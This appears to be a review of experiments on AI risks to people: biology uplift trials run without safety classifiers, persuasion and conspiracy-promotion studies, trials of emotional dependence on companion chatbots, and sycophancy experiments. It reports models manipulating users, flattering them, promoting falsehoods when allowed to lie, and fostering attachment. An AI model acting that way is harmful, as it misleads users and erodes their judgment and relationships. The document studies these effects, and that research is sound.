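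The study found no "material uplift" in biology, which had 139 participants. To count as material, a gain had to reach at least 10% of the scale, pass a significance test made stricter to allow for the many measures, and appear both when people wrote new plans and when they revised old ones. A real but modest improvement could fail any of these conditions, so the model may still have helped. Graders rated 19% of the biology plans written with the model as showing expert-level instruction, so good instruction by itself did not produce clearly better plans.

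In the test of revised plans, one group wrote a plan without the model on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. No group revised its plans without the model, so any improvement could partly reflect the extra day's work. This flaw should have made uplift easier to find, so the lack of material uplift in biology is a little more reassuring. In the radiological field, however, the model crossed the threshold.

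The laboratory trial's result may also not hold for newer models. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants in 2025, and they think a future trial could find more uplift. Their guess is reasonable because those mistakes kept many participants from reaching a stage where they could succeed. But it is based on tests of the models, not on new participants, and the same kind of evidence misled the forecasters before the first trial. As of November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described a laboratory trial with more advanced models as future work.

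### Testing with the safeguards off

The models in the laboratory trial ran without their safety classifiers, the programs that check conversations and block dangerous requests. Participants therefore had more help than an ordinary customer would have had, which suggests that the trial overstated the danger. Most of the other objections imply that it understated the danger.

Testing without safeguards is a fault if the aim is to learn how dangerous a product is as sold. But if refusals had stopped participants from getting help, the trial could not have shown whether the model was able to help them, or how much depends on the safeguards continuing to work. RAND's 2024 study had this problem, because its teams used public versions of the models and complained of refusals. Another reason to test without safeguards is that users can remove them from models with freely downloadable weights. These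 models tend to lag behind the best commercial ones, so a trial of a leading model without safeguards may give some idea of what a downloadable model will offer later.

To measure how much safeguards reduce uplift, researchers would need to test the same model with and without them. Gupta and colleagues did something close to this. After their model crossed the radiological threshold, Amazon trained it to resist the kinds of requests that had produced the gains and updated its content filters. In follow-up tests against the same criteria, the model no longer crossed the threshold.

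## Does talking to a model change people's minds? Persuasion experiments

The biology trials are about people who might use a model to harm others. A model could also harm the person talking to it, for example by convincing her of something false or talking her into a bad investment.

An easy way to test for manipulation is to have a second model label manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear, in the first model's replies. But Ibrahim and colleagues objected that these labels don't show that a reply manipulated anyone.

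In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind measured both how often a model used manipulative tactics and how it affected people. They had people discuss public policy with two versions of Gemini 3 Pro, each given the hidden goal of moving people towards one side. One version was instructed to use manipulative tactics, and the other was instructed not to deceive anyone. A labelling model flagged manipulative tactics in 30.3% of the first version's replies and 8.8% of the second's, but the two versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their opinions or agreed to sign a petition.

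People were also less likely to change their minds in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt. But Gemini may have used these appeals when someone was already resisting, so this doesn't prove that the appeals backfire.

### Measuring a change of opinion

In a typical persuasion experiment, each participant rates her agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talks to a model that has instructions to argue for it, and rates the statement again. A randomly chosen control group talks about something unrelated, or has no conversation. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that both groups start at an average of 45. Afterwards the first group averages 57 and the control group 47. The effect is

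57 − 47 = 10 points.

If answers shift by 12 points in the treatment group and by 2 points in the control group, the estimated effect is 10 points. The control group's answers may shift because the first question made people think. An average effect of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10, or that one person in five moved by 50 and the rest did not move. Some weeks later, the researchers ask both groups again to see how much of the difference remains.

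### What makes a model more persuasive

The largest experiments of this kind come from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and several universities. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. They reported 76,977 participants in their preprint. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, gives more than 42,000 for the published study, so many people probably took part more than once.

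On average, a conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points. Conversations with GPT-4o moved opinions 41% more than a 200-word persuasive message written by the same model, and conversations with GPT-4.5 moved them 52% more. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

Hackenburg and colleagues then compared different ways of making a model more persuasive.

| Change | Extra persuasion (points) |
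|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the main stage of training | +1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o of about the same size | +3.5 |
| Picking the most promising of several draft replies, open models | +2.3 |
| The same, commercial models | +0.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | +2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the person | +0.4 |

The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 drafts, and the second model chose one. Choosing replies this way raised the persuasive effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the same as the older version of GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without relying on a company that might refuse to help.

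Personalization had surprisingly little effect, given how much people worry about political messages tailored to their personal data. Telling the model to use psychological techniques, such as appealing to someone's moral values, worked less well than just telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Telling it to supply facts and evidence worked best, and models were generally more persuasive when they made more claims that someone could check.

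A later experiment supports this explanation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, set models against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the models by 4.6 points more than that. The models' messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the models to human message length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The models then did no better than debaters who had spent a further eight hours training against them.

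### Persuasion and accuracy

In the 2025 experiments, a model with web search rated 81% of the persuaders' claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed fairly well with those of professional fact-checkers. But most changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The 500 conversations that the researchers predicted would be most persuasive moved opinions by 15.9 points, and about 30% of the claims in them were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

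Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that the errors are a by-product of making so many claims, and that falsehood itself doesn't persuade. Telling one model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. In the debater study, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and the share of inaccurate claims was almost unrelated to whether people thought their partner had lied.

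The same method has shown a benefit. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence, while a control group chatted with it about an unrelated topic. Belief fell by about 20%, which would take someone from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale, and the effect was still there two months later. In September 2026, Costello and colleagues corrected their data, which reduced the number of believers in the main analysis from 2,190 to 2,044 but left the drop in belief at about 20%.

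A fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims true and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. A model that argues against a false belief has plenty of true material to draw on. Still, most participants believed the conspiracy theory afterwards. In Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories*, the psychologist Robbie Sutton welcomes the study but argues that the needs that draw people to conspiracy theories remain.

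Models might promote conspiracy theories as effectively as they debunk them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had models argue either for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. Models that were allowed to lie could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. People rated the model that promoted conspiracies as more informative than the one that debunked them, and they trusted AI more afterwards, so a survey of user satisfaction would have favoured the harmful model.

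Telling the model to use only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. These safeguards depend on whoever runs the model, and someone spreading a conspiracy theory would have no reason to use them.

### From opinions to actions

People may change their opinions without changing what they do. The DeepMind experiments, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, measured actions as well as opinions on policy, money and health. In the money task, people divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and could then stake a small bonus on their choice. In the health task, they chose between two food supplements and could give up part of a bonus for a trial supply. The funds, supplements and charities were invented, but participants learned this only at the end.

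The control group read one-sided cards instead of talking to Gemini. Conversation was clearly more effective than the cards for two of the six actions, agreeing to sign a petition and staking the bonus. It did not differ significantly from the cards for donations, requests for financial advice or either health action, perhaps partly because the health cards, which the researchers presented as reviews from other users, were unusually persuasive. Results in India differed from those in Britain and the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so effects measured only in Britain may not apply elsewhere.

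The UK AI Security Institute tested whether models could persuade people to sign real petitions. For *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) recruited 14,779 British adults and had models argue for causes such as nuclear disarmament and better treatment of farm pigs. Participants counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address on a petition website. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

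Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions, but it produced the smallest increase in signatures of the eight strategies in the second experiment (+16.2 points). A mixture of all the strategies produced the largest (+23.7 points). Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already had. An experiment that measured only opinions would have missed much of the increase in signatures.

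Hackenburg and colleagues also found almost no correlation (0.05) between how much a version of the chatbot changed opinions and how many signatures it produced. This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because the first experiment compared only 15 versions. By a standard formula, the 95% confidence interval for this correlation runs from about −0.5 to 0.5. The contrast between facts and the other strategies is a better reason to doubt that studies of opinion can predict action.

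The last part of the debater study compared models with professional fundraisers. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to a fundraiser raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by about 21 pence. The donations were real money, but people who give away pence from a bonus might not give larger sums of their own.

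### Do the effects carry over to real life?

The participants in nearly all these studies had agreed to talk to a stranger or a chatbot for pay. In the 2025 experiments, they could leave after two turns but stayed for seven on average. The researchers take this as a sign that the conversations engaged them, but people who have agreed to take part in a study may be more willing to keep talking than others would be.

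Political campaigns have to find people willing to talk. In CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, a partner at one Democratic firm said the firm had sent over 3 million text messages during the 2026 midterm campaign, which led to over 35,000 conversations with voters. At roughly one conversation for every 86 texts, the average effect would be about 0.1 points per text even if each conversation shifted a voter's views by 10 points.

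Simon argues that getting people's attention is much harder than persuading them once they are listening. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. At those prices, AI would save campaigns a useful amount of money but would hardly transform campaigning. The researchers who ran the largest experiments mostly agree, calling attention a critical bottleneck and saying it is unclear whether people would hold such long political conversations outside a survey.

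Another objection is that participants may tell researchers what they think the researchers want to hear. To check how long the effects lasted, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted people from the debater study 5 to 10 months later. Among those who answered, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. In the fundraising experiment, the researchers gave participants a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later and found no lasting effect of either the models or the human persuaders on donations.

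The researchers argue that politeness or inattention can't easily explain effects that last for months. This is a good defence of the remaining 1.9 points, but it hardly applies to the other 11, which may have been real changes that faded or answers that never reflected a change. A better argument is that participants didn't know whether their partner was a person or a model, so a wish to please should have helped the human persuaders too. The signatures and donations are also harder to dismiss as politeness, because they required people to give something up.

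Votes are harder to study. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), an AFP report, describes experiments around national elections in which about one in ten participants in Canada and Poland, and about one in 25 in the United States, changed whom they said they would vote for. David Rand, a senior author, acknowledged that voting intentions are not the same as votes. He added that about a third of the American effect remained after a month, and that evidence of effects lasting that long is rare in social science.

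Most participants also heard only one side. In the 2026 conspiracy experiments, a later correction reversed the effect of talking to a model that had promoted a theory. In an election, each side's messages may partly cancel the other's, though this would not help people who never see a correction.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if models were better persuaders than any human, their influence should be visible by now, and that there is no evidence of it. This lack of evidence is a weak argument so far. A consultant told CBS News that campaigns were still experimenting with the technology, and an effect of a point or two would be hard to spot in an election result.

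*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) offers more direct evidence from a field experiment that randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group had a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second had an ordinary chatbot, and the third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

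| Condition | Change in attitude (standard deviations) | Equivalent change on a yes/no question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

If the three groups were about the same size, the study was very unlikely to miss a hidden effect close in size to the open one. It also reproduced the large effect seen in survey experiments, so its participants were not unusually hard to persuade. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force people to talk about politics.

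This is the best evidence so far that the effects shrink outside the laboratory, but it concerns one policy and a chatbot that could discuss it only when the subject came up. Some people bring up politics themselves, as NPR's reporters did when they asked chatbots whom to vote for. If a company instructed its chatbot to favour one side, the effect on a voter who asked for advice might be closer to that of the open conversation.

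## Weeks of conversation: trials of emotional dependence on chatbots

A persuasion experiment can detect a change of opinion minutes after a conversation ends, but the signs of emotional dependence appear over weeks. A user talks to a companion chatbot for longer than she meant to, gets upset when the service is down, or stops calling her friends. Each conversation along the way may look harmless, as in Ibrahim and colleagues' example of the student with an AI companion.

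To detect such changes, researchers run longitudinal trials. They randomly assign people a style or amount of chatbot use and ask them the same questions repeatedly over several weeks. Loneliness and dependence are largely feelings, so these trials rely on validated scales, which are questionnaires that researchers have already tested. For example, they may have checked whether people answer related items consistently and whether the scores agree with other signs of the same problem.

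Dropout can bias the results even when researchers assign people at random. Suppose that 20 of 100 people assigned a chatbot become one point lonelier and the other 80 don't change, so the average rises by 0.20. If half of those 20 drop out, the average among the remaining 90 rises by only 0.11. Adjusting for loneliness at the start wouldn't help if the dropouts began no lonelier than anyone else.

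### ChatGPT every day for four weeks

In early 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a trial and a companion analysis of usage logs. For the trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked American adults to talk to ChatGPT for five minutes a day, or longer if they wished, for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice. They also randomly assigned people to talk about anything they liked, a set personal topic each day (such as what they were most grateful for) or a set impersonal one (such as how history shaped modern technology), which made nine groups in all.

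Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 completed the study, about 109 per group. The loss of the other 61% could easily have produced a bias as large as the effects described below.

Fang and colleagues measured loneliness, contact with family and friends, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, including preoccupation and loss of control. They took the dependence questions from a scale about craving another person and reworded them to refer to a chatbot, so the scale's earlier validation may not apply. People needed some experience of the chatbot before they could answer the questions on dependence and problematic use, so the researchers took the starting scores for both after the first week and could not measure any change during that week.

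The table gives differences in points on each scale at the end of the trial. A dash means that Fang and colleagues reported no significant difference.

| Outcome (scale) | Starting average | Neutral voice vs text | Engaging voice vs text | Personal vs free topics | Each standard deviation of extra daily use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1–4) | 2.22 | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Contact with people (0–5) | 3.23 | – | – | – | −0.05 |
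| Emotional dependence (1–5) | 1.45 | −0.07 | −0.11 | −0.06 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use (1–5) | 1.20 | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.04 |

All of these effects are small. The largest difference between groups was 0.11 points on the dependence scale, or about 0.15 standard deviations, and most people scored near the bottom of that scale throughout.

Fang and colleagues further weakened the evidence for these group differences by adjusting for how long people used the chatbot each day, which depended partly on which chatbot they had. People averaged 4.35 minutes with text and 6.16 with the engaging voice. If the engaging voice harmed people by keeping them talking, the adjustment would hide that harm. It may also have compared different kinds of people, because typing to a chatbot for ten minutes a day is more unusual than talking to one for that long. The advantages of voice also shrank or disappeared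 among heavier users. These figures, which come from the March 2025 version of a paper that Fang and colleagues revised that October, are too weak to show that voice protects people from dependence.

Across all groups, people were slightly less lonely at the end of the month but also socialized slightly less with other people. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the season could explain both changes, as the researchers acknowledge.

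### What heavy use can and can't show

The last column of the table, which attracted the most concern, shows only a correlation, because people chose how much to use ChatGPT beyond the minimum. Heavier use might have led them to withdraw from friends, or people who were already withdrawing might have turned to ChatGPT. Another event, such as a break-up in the second week, could also have caused both the heavier use and the withdrawal.

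The companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), looked at these links in more detail. People who used ChatGPT more tended to lose more contact with others during the month (a correlation of −0.22, or about 5% of the variation). But people with less contact at the start also went on to use it more (−0.09), so isolation probably leads to some of the use, and each could increase the other. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) describes earlier research in which people turned to AI companions out of loneliness and continued use then deepened their disconnection.

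People who began with little social contact also tended to have more by the end. Phang and colleagues suggest that this is regression to the mean. Someone who fills in a questionnaire during an unusually lonely week will probably score closer to their normal level next time, whatever they do in between.

Fang and colleagues set the same minimum daily usage time for everyone, so their trial can't show whether heavy use causes harm. To test that, researchers would have to randomly assign people to different amounts of use, such as five minutes or an hour a day. The heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day, so the trial also provides no evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

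### Three million conversations

Phang and colleagues also studied ordinary use of ChatGPT. They compared a random sample of voice users with "power users", who had been among the 1,000 people sending the most voice messages on at least one day. A language model checked over 3 million conversations for signs of emotion, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name, so that no person had to read them. The researchers also collected 4,076 survey responses and linked them to the users' accounts.

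Every sign was more common in power users' conversations, in some cases more than twice as common. But most power users rarely or never showed a given sign, while a few showed it in over half of their conversations, a pattern that an average across the whole platform would hide. People who called ChatGPT a friend in the survey had more emotional conversations, which is some evidence that the automatic labels were informative, but only about 400 people both answered the survey and had enough conversations in English.

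Without the trial, researchers might have wrongly concluded from the logs that voice draws people into emotional conversations. In an initial sample of ordinary conversations, most signs of emotion were 3 to 10 times as common in voice as in text. But when Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to voice or text, the text conversations contained more emotion overall. Phang and colleagues conclude that people who want emotional conversations tend to choose voice.

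### Turning friendliness up and down

In a survey of 2,028 British adults, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general-purpose products like ChatGPT. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) began with this survey, then used a trial to test how people respond to a chatbot that seeks a relationship with them by joking, claiming feelings and experiences, and showing a personal interest in them.

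A written instruction to be friendly is hard to vary in small steps, and a user can talk the model out of it. Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector instead. As a model processes text, it represents the text as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained a further list, *v*, that pushes the model towards relationship-seeking replies, and added a multiple of it partway through the model's calculations:

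new numbers = original numbers + λ × *v*

The model, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, behaves as usual at λ = 0. Positive values make it warmer, and negative values make it colder and more formal. The trial compared values of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, much as a drug trial compares doses.

Participants talked to their version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned whether participants discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the model could remember earlier conversations. About 90% of those who enrolled finished, and dropout didn't differ between groups, so this trial is much less vulnerable to the bias described above. The table compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones.

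| Outcome | Difference (warm minus cold) |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was, first session (0–100) | +11 |
| How engaging the model was, twentieth session (0–100) | +4 |
| Feeling understood by the model (0–100) | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over (0–100) | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future (0–100) | +5.8 |
| Emotional health (standard deviations) | 0.00 (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) |
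| Social health (standard deviations) | +0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10) |

A single session would have been misleading. The warm models' lead in engagement fell by almost two thirds over the month, yet people who had used them were sadder to stop and more eager to find AI companionship elsewhere. Using the warm models for four weeks had no detectable effect on people's mental health or social lives, and the confidence intervals are narrow enough to rule out all but very small average effects.

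The effects on attachment peaked at λ = 0.5, and the warmest model put some people off. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 is at about 0.28, so a company that made its product a little friendlier could increase attachment without improving anyone's well-being.

Kirk and colleagues also report that 23% of participants showed signs of dependency, meaning that they liked the model less over time but grew sadder about parting from it. For every 23 people given a warm model instead of a cold one, one more fitted this pattern. The label "dependency" is too strong, because even a slight fall in liking and a slight rise in sadness were enough to qualify, and average sadness rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose access for good. The difference between warm and cold models is sounder evidence than the 23%, because everyone was about to lose access,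 whichever model they had.

At the end, participants could say goodbye to their model or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, so it is a useful check on the questionnaires. 44% of participants said goodbye, and their odds of doing so were twice those of people in a separate study who had talked to a model only once. However, the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to the two studies, and goodbye rates didn't differ significantly between the warm and cold models.

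People who discussed personal matters relied on the model more than those who discussed politics (+8.6 points), and they finished with slightly worse emotional health (−0.06 standard deviations). In Fang and colleagues' trial, personal topics were associated with slightly less dependence, though that trial compared them with topics people chose themselves. Neither trial supports a simple rule about whether chatbots should discuss feelings.

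### Comparing chatbots with something else

These trials mostly compared one chatbot with another, which can't show whether people would have been better off without any. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial that randomly assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games every day. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming. This is evidence against the idea that companions are inherently addictive, but people given a companion for a study may be less drawn to it than people who go looking for one. With about 90 people per group, the trial could also have missed modest differences.

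Observational studies follow people who chose to use an AI companion. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) finds that sustained companionship predicts lower well-being through reduced contact with other people. Someone who was already withdrawing from friends for another reason could show the same pattern.

Agreement between the studies is encouraging because they use different models, comparison groups and questionnaires. But none of this later work repeats the OpenAI and MIT trial, so nobody has checked the original effects directly.

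### Flattery and apologies

Besides changing the model's warmth, Kirk and colleagues' steering vector made it much more sycophantic (too ready to agree with or flatter the user) in tests of the model alone. Some of the attachment in their trial may therefore have been a response to flattery.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied flattery directly in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first ran a static test of 11 models, using posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. When the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

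Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) then ran three experiments with 2,405 people, described in the preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their lives, such as leaving someone out, and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. One version of the model was told to treat the person's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite.

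| Outcome | Flattering model compared with critical model |
|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right (1–7) | +1.04 points |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends (1–7) | −0.49 points |
| Rated quality of the replies | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using the model again for similar questions | 13% higher |

The effects on people's judgment were larger in the other two experiments, where participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply. They then wrote to the other person in the dispute, and 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one. Telling people that a human had written the reply made them trust it more but didn't change how much it influenced them.

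Cheng and colleagues describe this as flattery reducing people's willingness to repair a conflict. But the experiments compared the flattering model only with a critical one, so some or all of the difference could come from the critical model making people more willing to apologise. The researchers left out a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as approval.

It is also unclear whether more apologies were better in the live experiment, since some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The imagined disputes came from posts where the forum had blamed the writer, but the real conflicts were deliberately ambiguous, and nobody heard the other side.

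The ratings are harder to dismiss. People preferred the model that told them they were right, so a company that trains on user ratings has a reason to keep the flattery, whatever its effect on users' relationships.

A single session can't show whether such effects build up. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a three-week trial, one of five studies with 3,075 people in total. Participants talked every other day to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, while a control group had no AI. The trial could therefore compare sycophantic AI both with other AI and with no AI, which the earlier experiments could not. The paper concludes that sycophantic AI makes dealing with other people seem harder and less rewarding over time.

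### Exposing people to possible harm

In all of these experiments, researchers deliberately gave people something they suspected might be bad for them. The usual safeguard is informed consent, but a person who knows in advance that a chatbot will flatter her will probably respond differently. Cheng and colleagues therefore explained the manipulation afterwards and made clear to participants that the chatbot's verdict on their behaviour was not a real judgment. They also limited the conversations to relatively minor conflicts.

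Phang and colleagues recruited volunteers for a separate trial, although OpenAI could technically have changed ChatGPT for some of its customers and observed the effects. They did so partly because, they argue, users should know about and opt in to any experiment on their emotional well-being.

Participants can normally leave a study whenever they like, but this protects them less when the suspected harm is a growing wish to keep using the chatbot. Payment gives them another reason to stay. Fang and colleagues paid $100 for completing the month, and Kirk and colleagues paid bonuses for completed weeks.

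Researchers therefore also need stopping rules, which set in advance when they will end a trial or withdraw a participant, for example if a depression score exceeds a certain level. Fang and colleagues monitored daily use for extremes, found none, and included details of mental health support with every survey. Kirk and colleagues provided a "Report Harm" button that ended the conversation and alerted the team, and participants pressed it only for technical problems. The lack of other reports is reassuring about sudden distress, but people may not recognise attachment as harm while it develops.

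A stopping rule can distort the results. If researchers withdraw everyone whose score gets too high and analyse only those who finish, the worst cases disappear from the average. They can avoid this by counting each withdrawal as a bad outcome.

### The people missing from the trials

An ethics committee is unlikely to let researchers give a suicidal teenager a chatbot designed to encourage attachment, because the teenager would bear a serious risk and most of the benefit would go to other people. Both month-long trials accepted only adults. Others at risk may never volunteer, or may not complete the month. Fang and colleagues excluded anyone who missed the daily task three days in a row, which could easily happen to someone with severe depression.

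As a result, the trials are much better at detecting small changes in many people than severe harm to a few. Suppose that a chatbot seriously harms one user in 1,000. A perfectly representative trial of 981 people would still have a 37% chance of including no such user, and any one group of 109 would have a 90% chance. The same rate would mean 400,000 people harmed among the 400 million who used ChatGPT each week in early 2025. A trial that leaves out the people most at risk is even less likely to include someone who is harmed.

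Kirk and colleagues' finding of no average effect on mental health is good evidence about typical British adults who chat for ten minutes a day, but hardly any evidence about people in crisis. The researchers point to reports of severe harm among vulnerable users. The exclusion can also hide benefits, because lonely or anxious people may have the most to gain from a supportive conversation.

Through interviews and users' own accounts, researchers can reach some of the people whom trials miss. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a user of an AI companion described feeling sad about confiding in it "because it feels like I have no one else". Such accounts show what dependence can be like, but not how common it is or whether the chatbot caused it.

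A safer experiment would recruit people who already use a chatbot heavily and randomly offer some of them help to cut down. It would test removing a suspected harm, so an ethics committee could more easily approve it for people at risk. It would still need careful stopping rules, because users of companion chatbots report distress when a chatbot they are attached to changes.

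## Replacing recruited participants with chat logs and simulated users

Researchers commonly replace recruited participants with chat logs or with user simulators, which are language models that play the part of a person using a chatbot. A simulator can play a depressed teenager without putting any teenager at risk. Researchers can also run thousands of simulated conversations overnight and repeat them for every new chatbot, which would be far too slow and expensive with recruited participants.

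### Building a simulated user

The simplest simulator is an ordinary language model with written instructions. To simulate the woman with the heater, the instructions might give her goal (to find out how many amps it draws), what she knows (it says 2,300 watts on the label) and how she writes (short messages, no technical terms). A program then runs the test:

1. The simulator writes an opening message, unless the researchers have supplied one.
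2. The program sends the message to the chatbot and passes the reply back to the simulator, which writes the next message.
3. The conversation ends when the simulator has its answer or reaches a limit on the number of turns.
4. A script, a person or another language model scores the conversation or the final answer.

Small choices in this design can change the result. If the instructions include the full benchmark question, the simulator can copy it out, which makes the test hardly different from a static benchmark. The rule for stopping also matters, because real people give up. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that in τ-bench, a popular test of customer service chatbots, the simulated customer can't decide to drop the request. Allowing it to leave may not be enough. The same paper describes a Google study that told simulated shoppers to quit if they got too annoyed,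 but they still didn't behave realistically.

### Simulated patients in the Oxford study

Bean and colleagues repeated their medical advice trial with GPT-4o in place of the participants. They told GPT-4o to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, use everyday language, keep its messages short and not invent symptoms. It consulted the same three chatbots about the same ten scenarios and answered the same two questions. The researchers ran ten conversations for each of the 30 combinations of chatbot and scenario.

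| | Chatbots alone | Simulated patients | Real participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a relevant condition | 94.9% | 60.7% | under 34.5% |
| Chooses the right care | 56.3% | 57.3% | under 44.2% |

The simulation reproduced some of the loss that occurs when people describe an illness to a chatbot, but not the drop in how often they chose the right care.

Simulated patients also varied far too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten chose the right care or all ten chose the wrong care. Running the same instructions ten times is more like asking one patient ten times than asking ten patients. The published margin of error for the 57.3% is 5.6 percentage points, calculated as if the 300 conversations were independent. If each combination counts only once, the margin is about 18 points.

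A simulation with the wrong average could still be useful if it showed which scenarios people find hard. Bean and colleagues checked this by fitting a straight line to the simulated and real scores. For the choice of care, the slope was between 0.20 and 0.33, depending on the chatbot. Since nearly all the simulated scores were 0% or 100%, a slope of 0.33 means that people were about 33 percentage points more accurate in the scenarios that simulated patients always got right than in those they always got wrong. This suggests some predictive value, but each slope was fitted to ten scenarios, and only the one for GPT-4o was clearly above zero. For naming conditions, the slopes were all zero or slightly negative, so a developer could not have used the simulation to find out which illnesses users would fail to recognise.

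### Training a simulator on real conversations

Chang and colleagues tried to teach a simulator to make the mistakes people make by fine-tuning GPT-4o on the ChatBench conversations about 237 questions. If a participant sent two messages and then chose C, her conversation provides three training examples: the question followed by her first message, the conversation so far followed by her second, and the whole conversation followed by "Answer: C". The simulator learns from her answer even if it is wrong.

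They then tested the simulator on the other 159 questions, with ten new conversations per question for each chatbot. The table shows how well three methods predicted the share of real users who got each question right.

| Method | Correlation, GPT-4o | Correlation, Llama | Average error, GPT-4o | Average error, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot alone, free text | 0.49 | 0.61 | 20 points | 20 points |
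| Untrained simulator | 0.41 | 0.39 | 19 points | 23 points |
| Trained simulator | 0.63 | 0.65 | 15 points | 17 points |

The untrained simulator's scores correlated less with real users' results than the scores of the chatbot alone did. It got far too many questions right every time. Training raised the correlations from about 0.4 to about 0.64 and reduced the errors. The fairest comparison is with the chatbot alone, which needs no simulator. The trained simulator's correlation was substantially higher than the chatbot's for GPT-4o, but only slightly higher for Llama.

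The test was also easier than the one a developer would face. The questions were new, but the simulator had been trained on data from the same two chatbots and many of the same participants. A developer would want to predict how people will do with a chatbot that nobody has used yet, and this experiment can't show whether the simulator would do that.

### Simulations that measure the chatbot

Simulated users may be more dependable when researchers are measuring the chatbot's behaviour. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) counted how often chatbots showed 14 human-like behaviours, such as expressing empathy or claiming to have a body. Lujain Ibrahim also led the argument for interactive tests described at the start, under which simulated users were acceptable only if researchers checked the results against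 real people.

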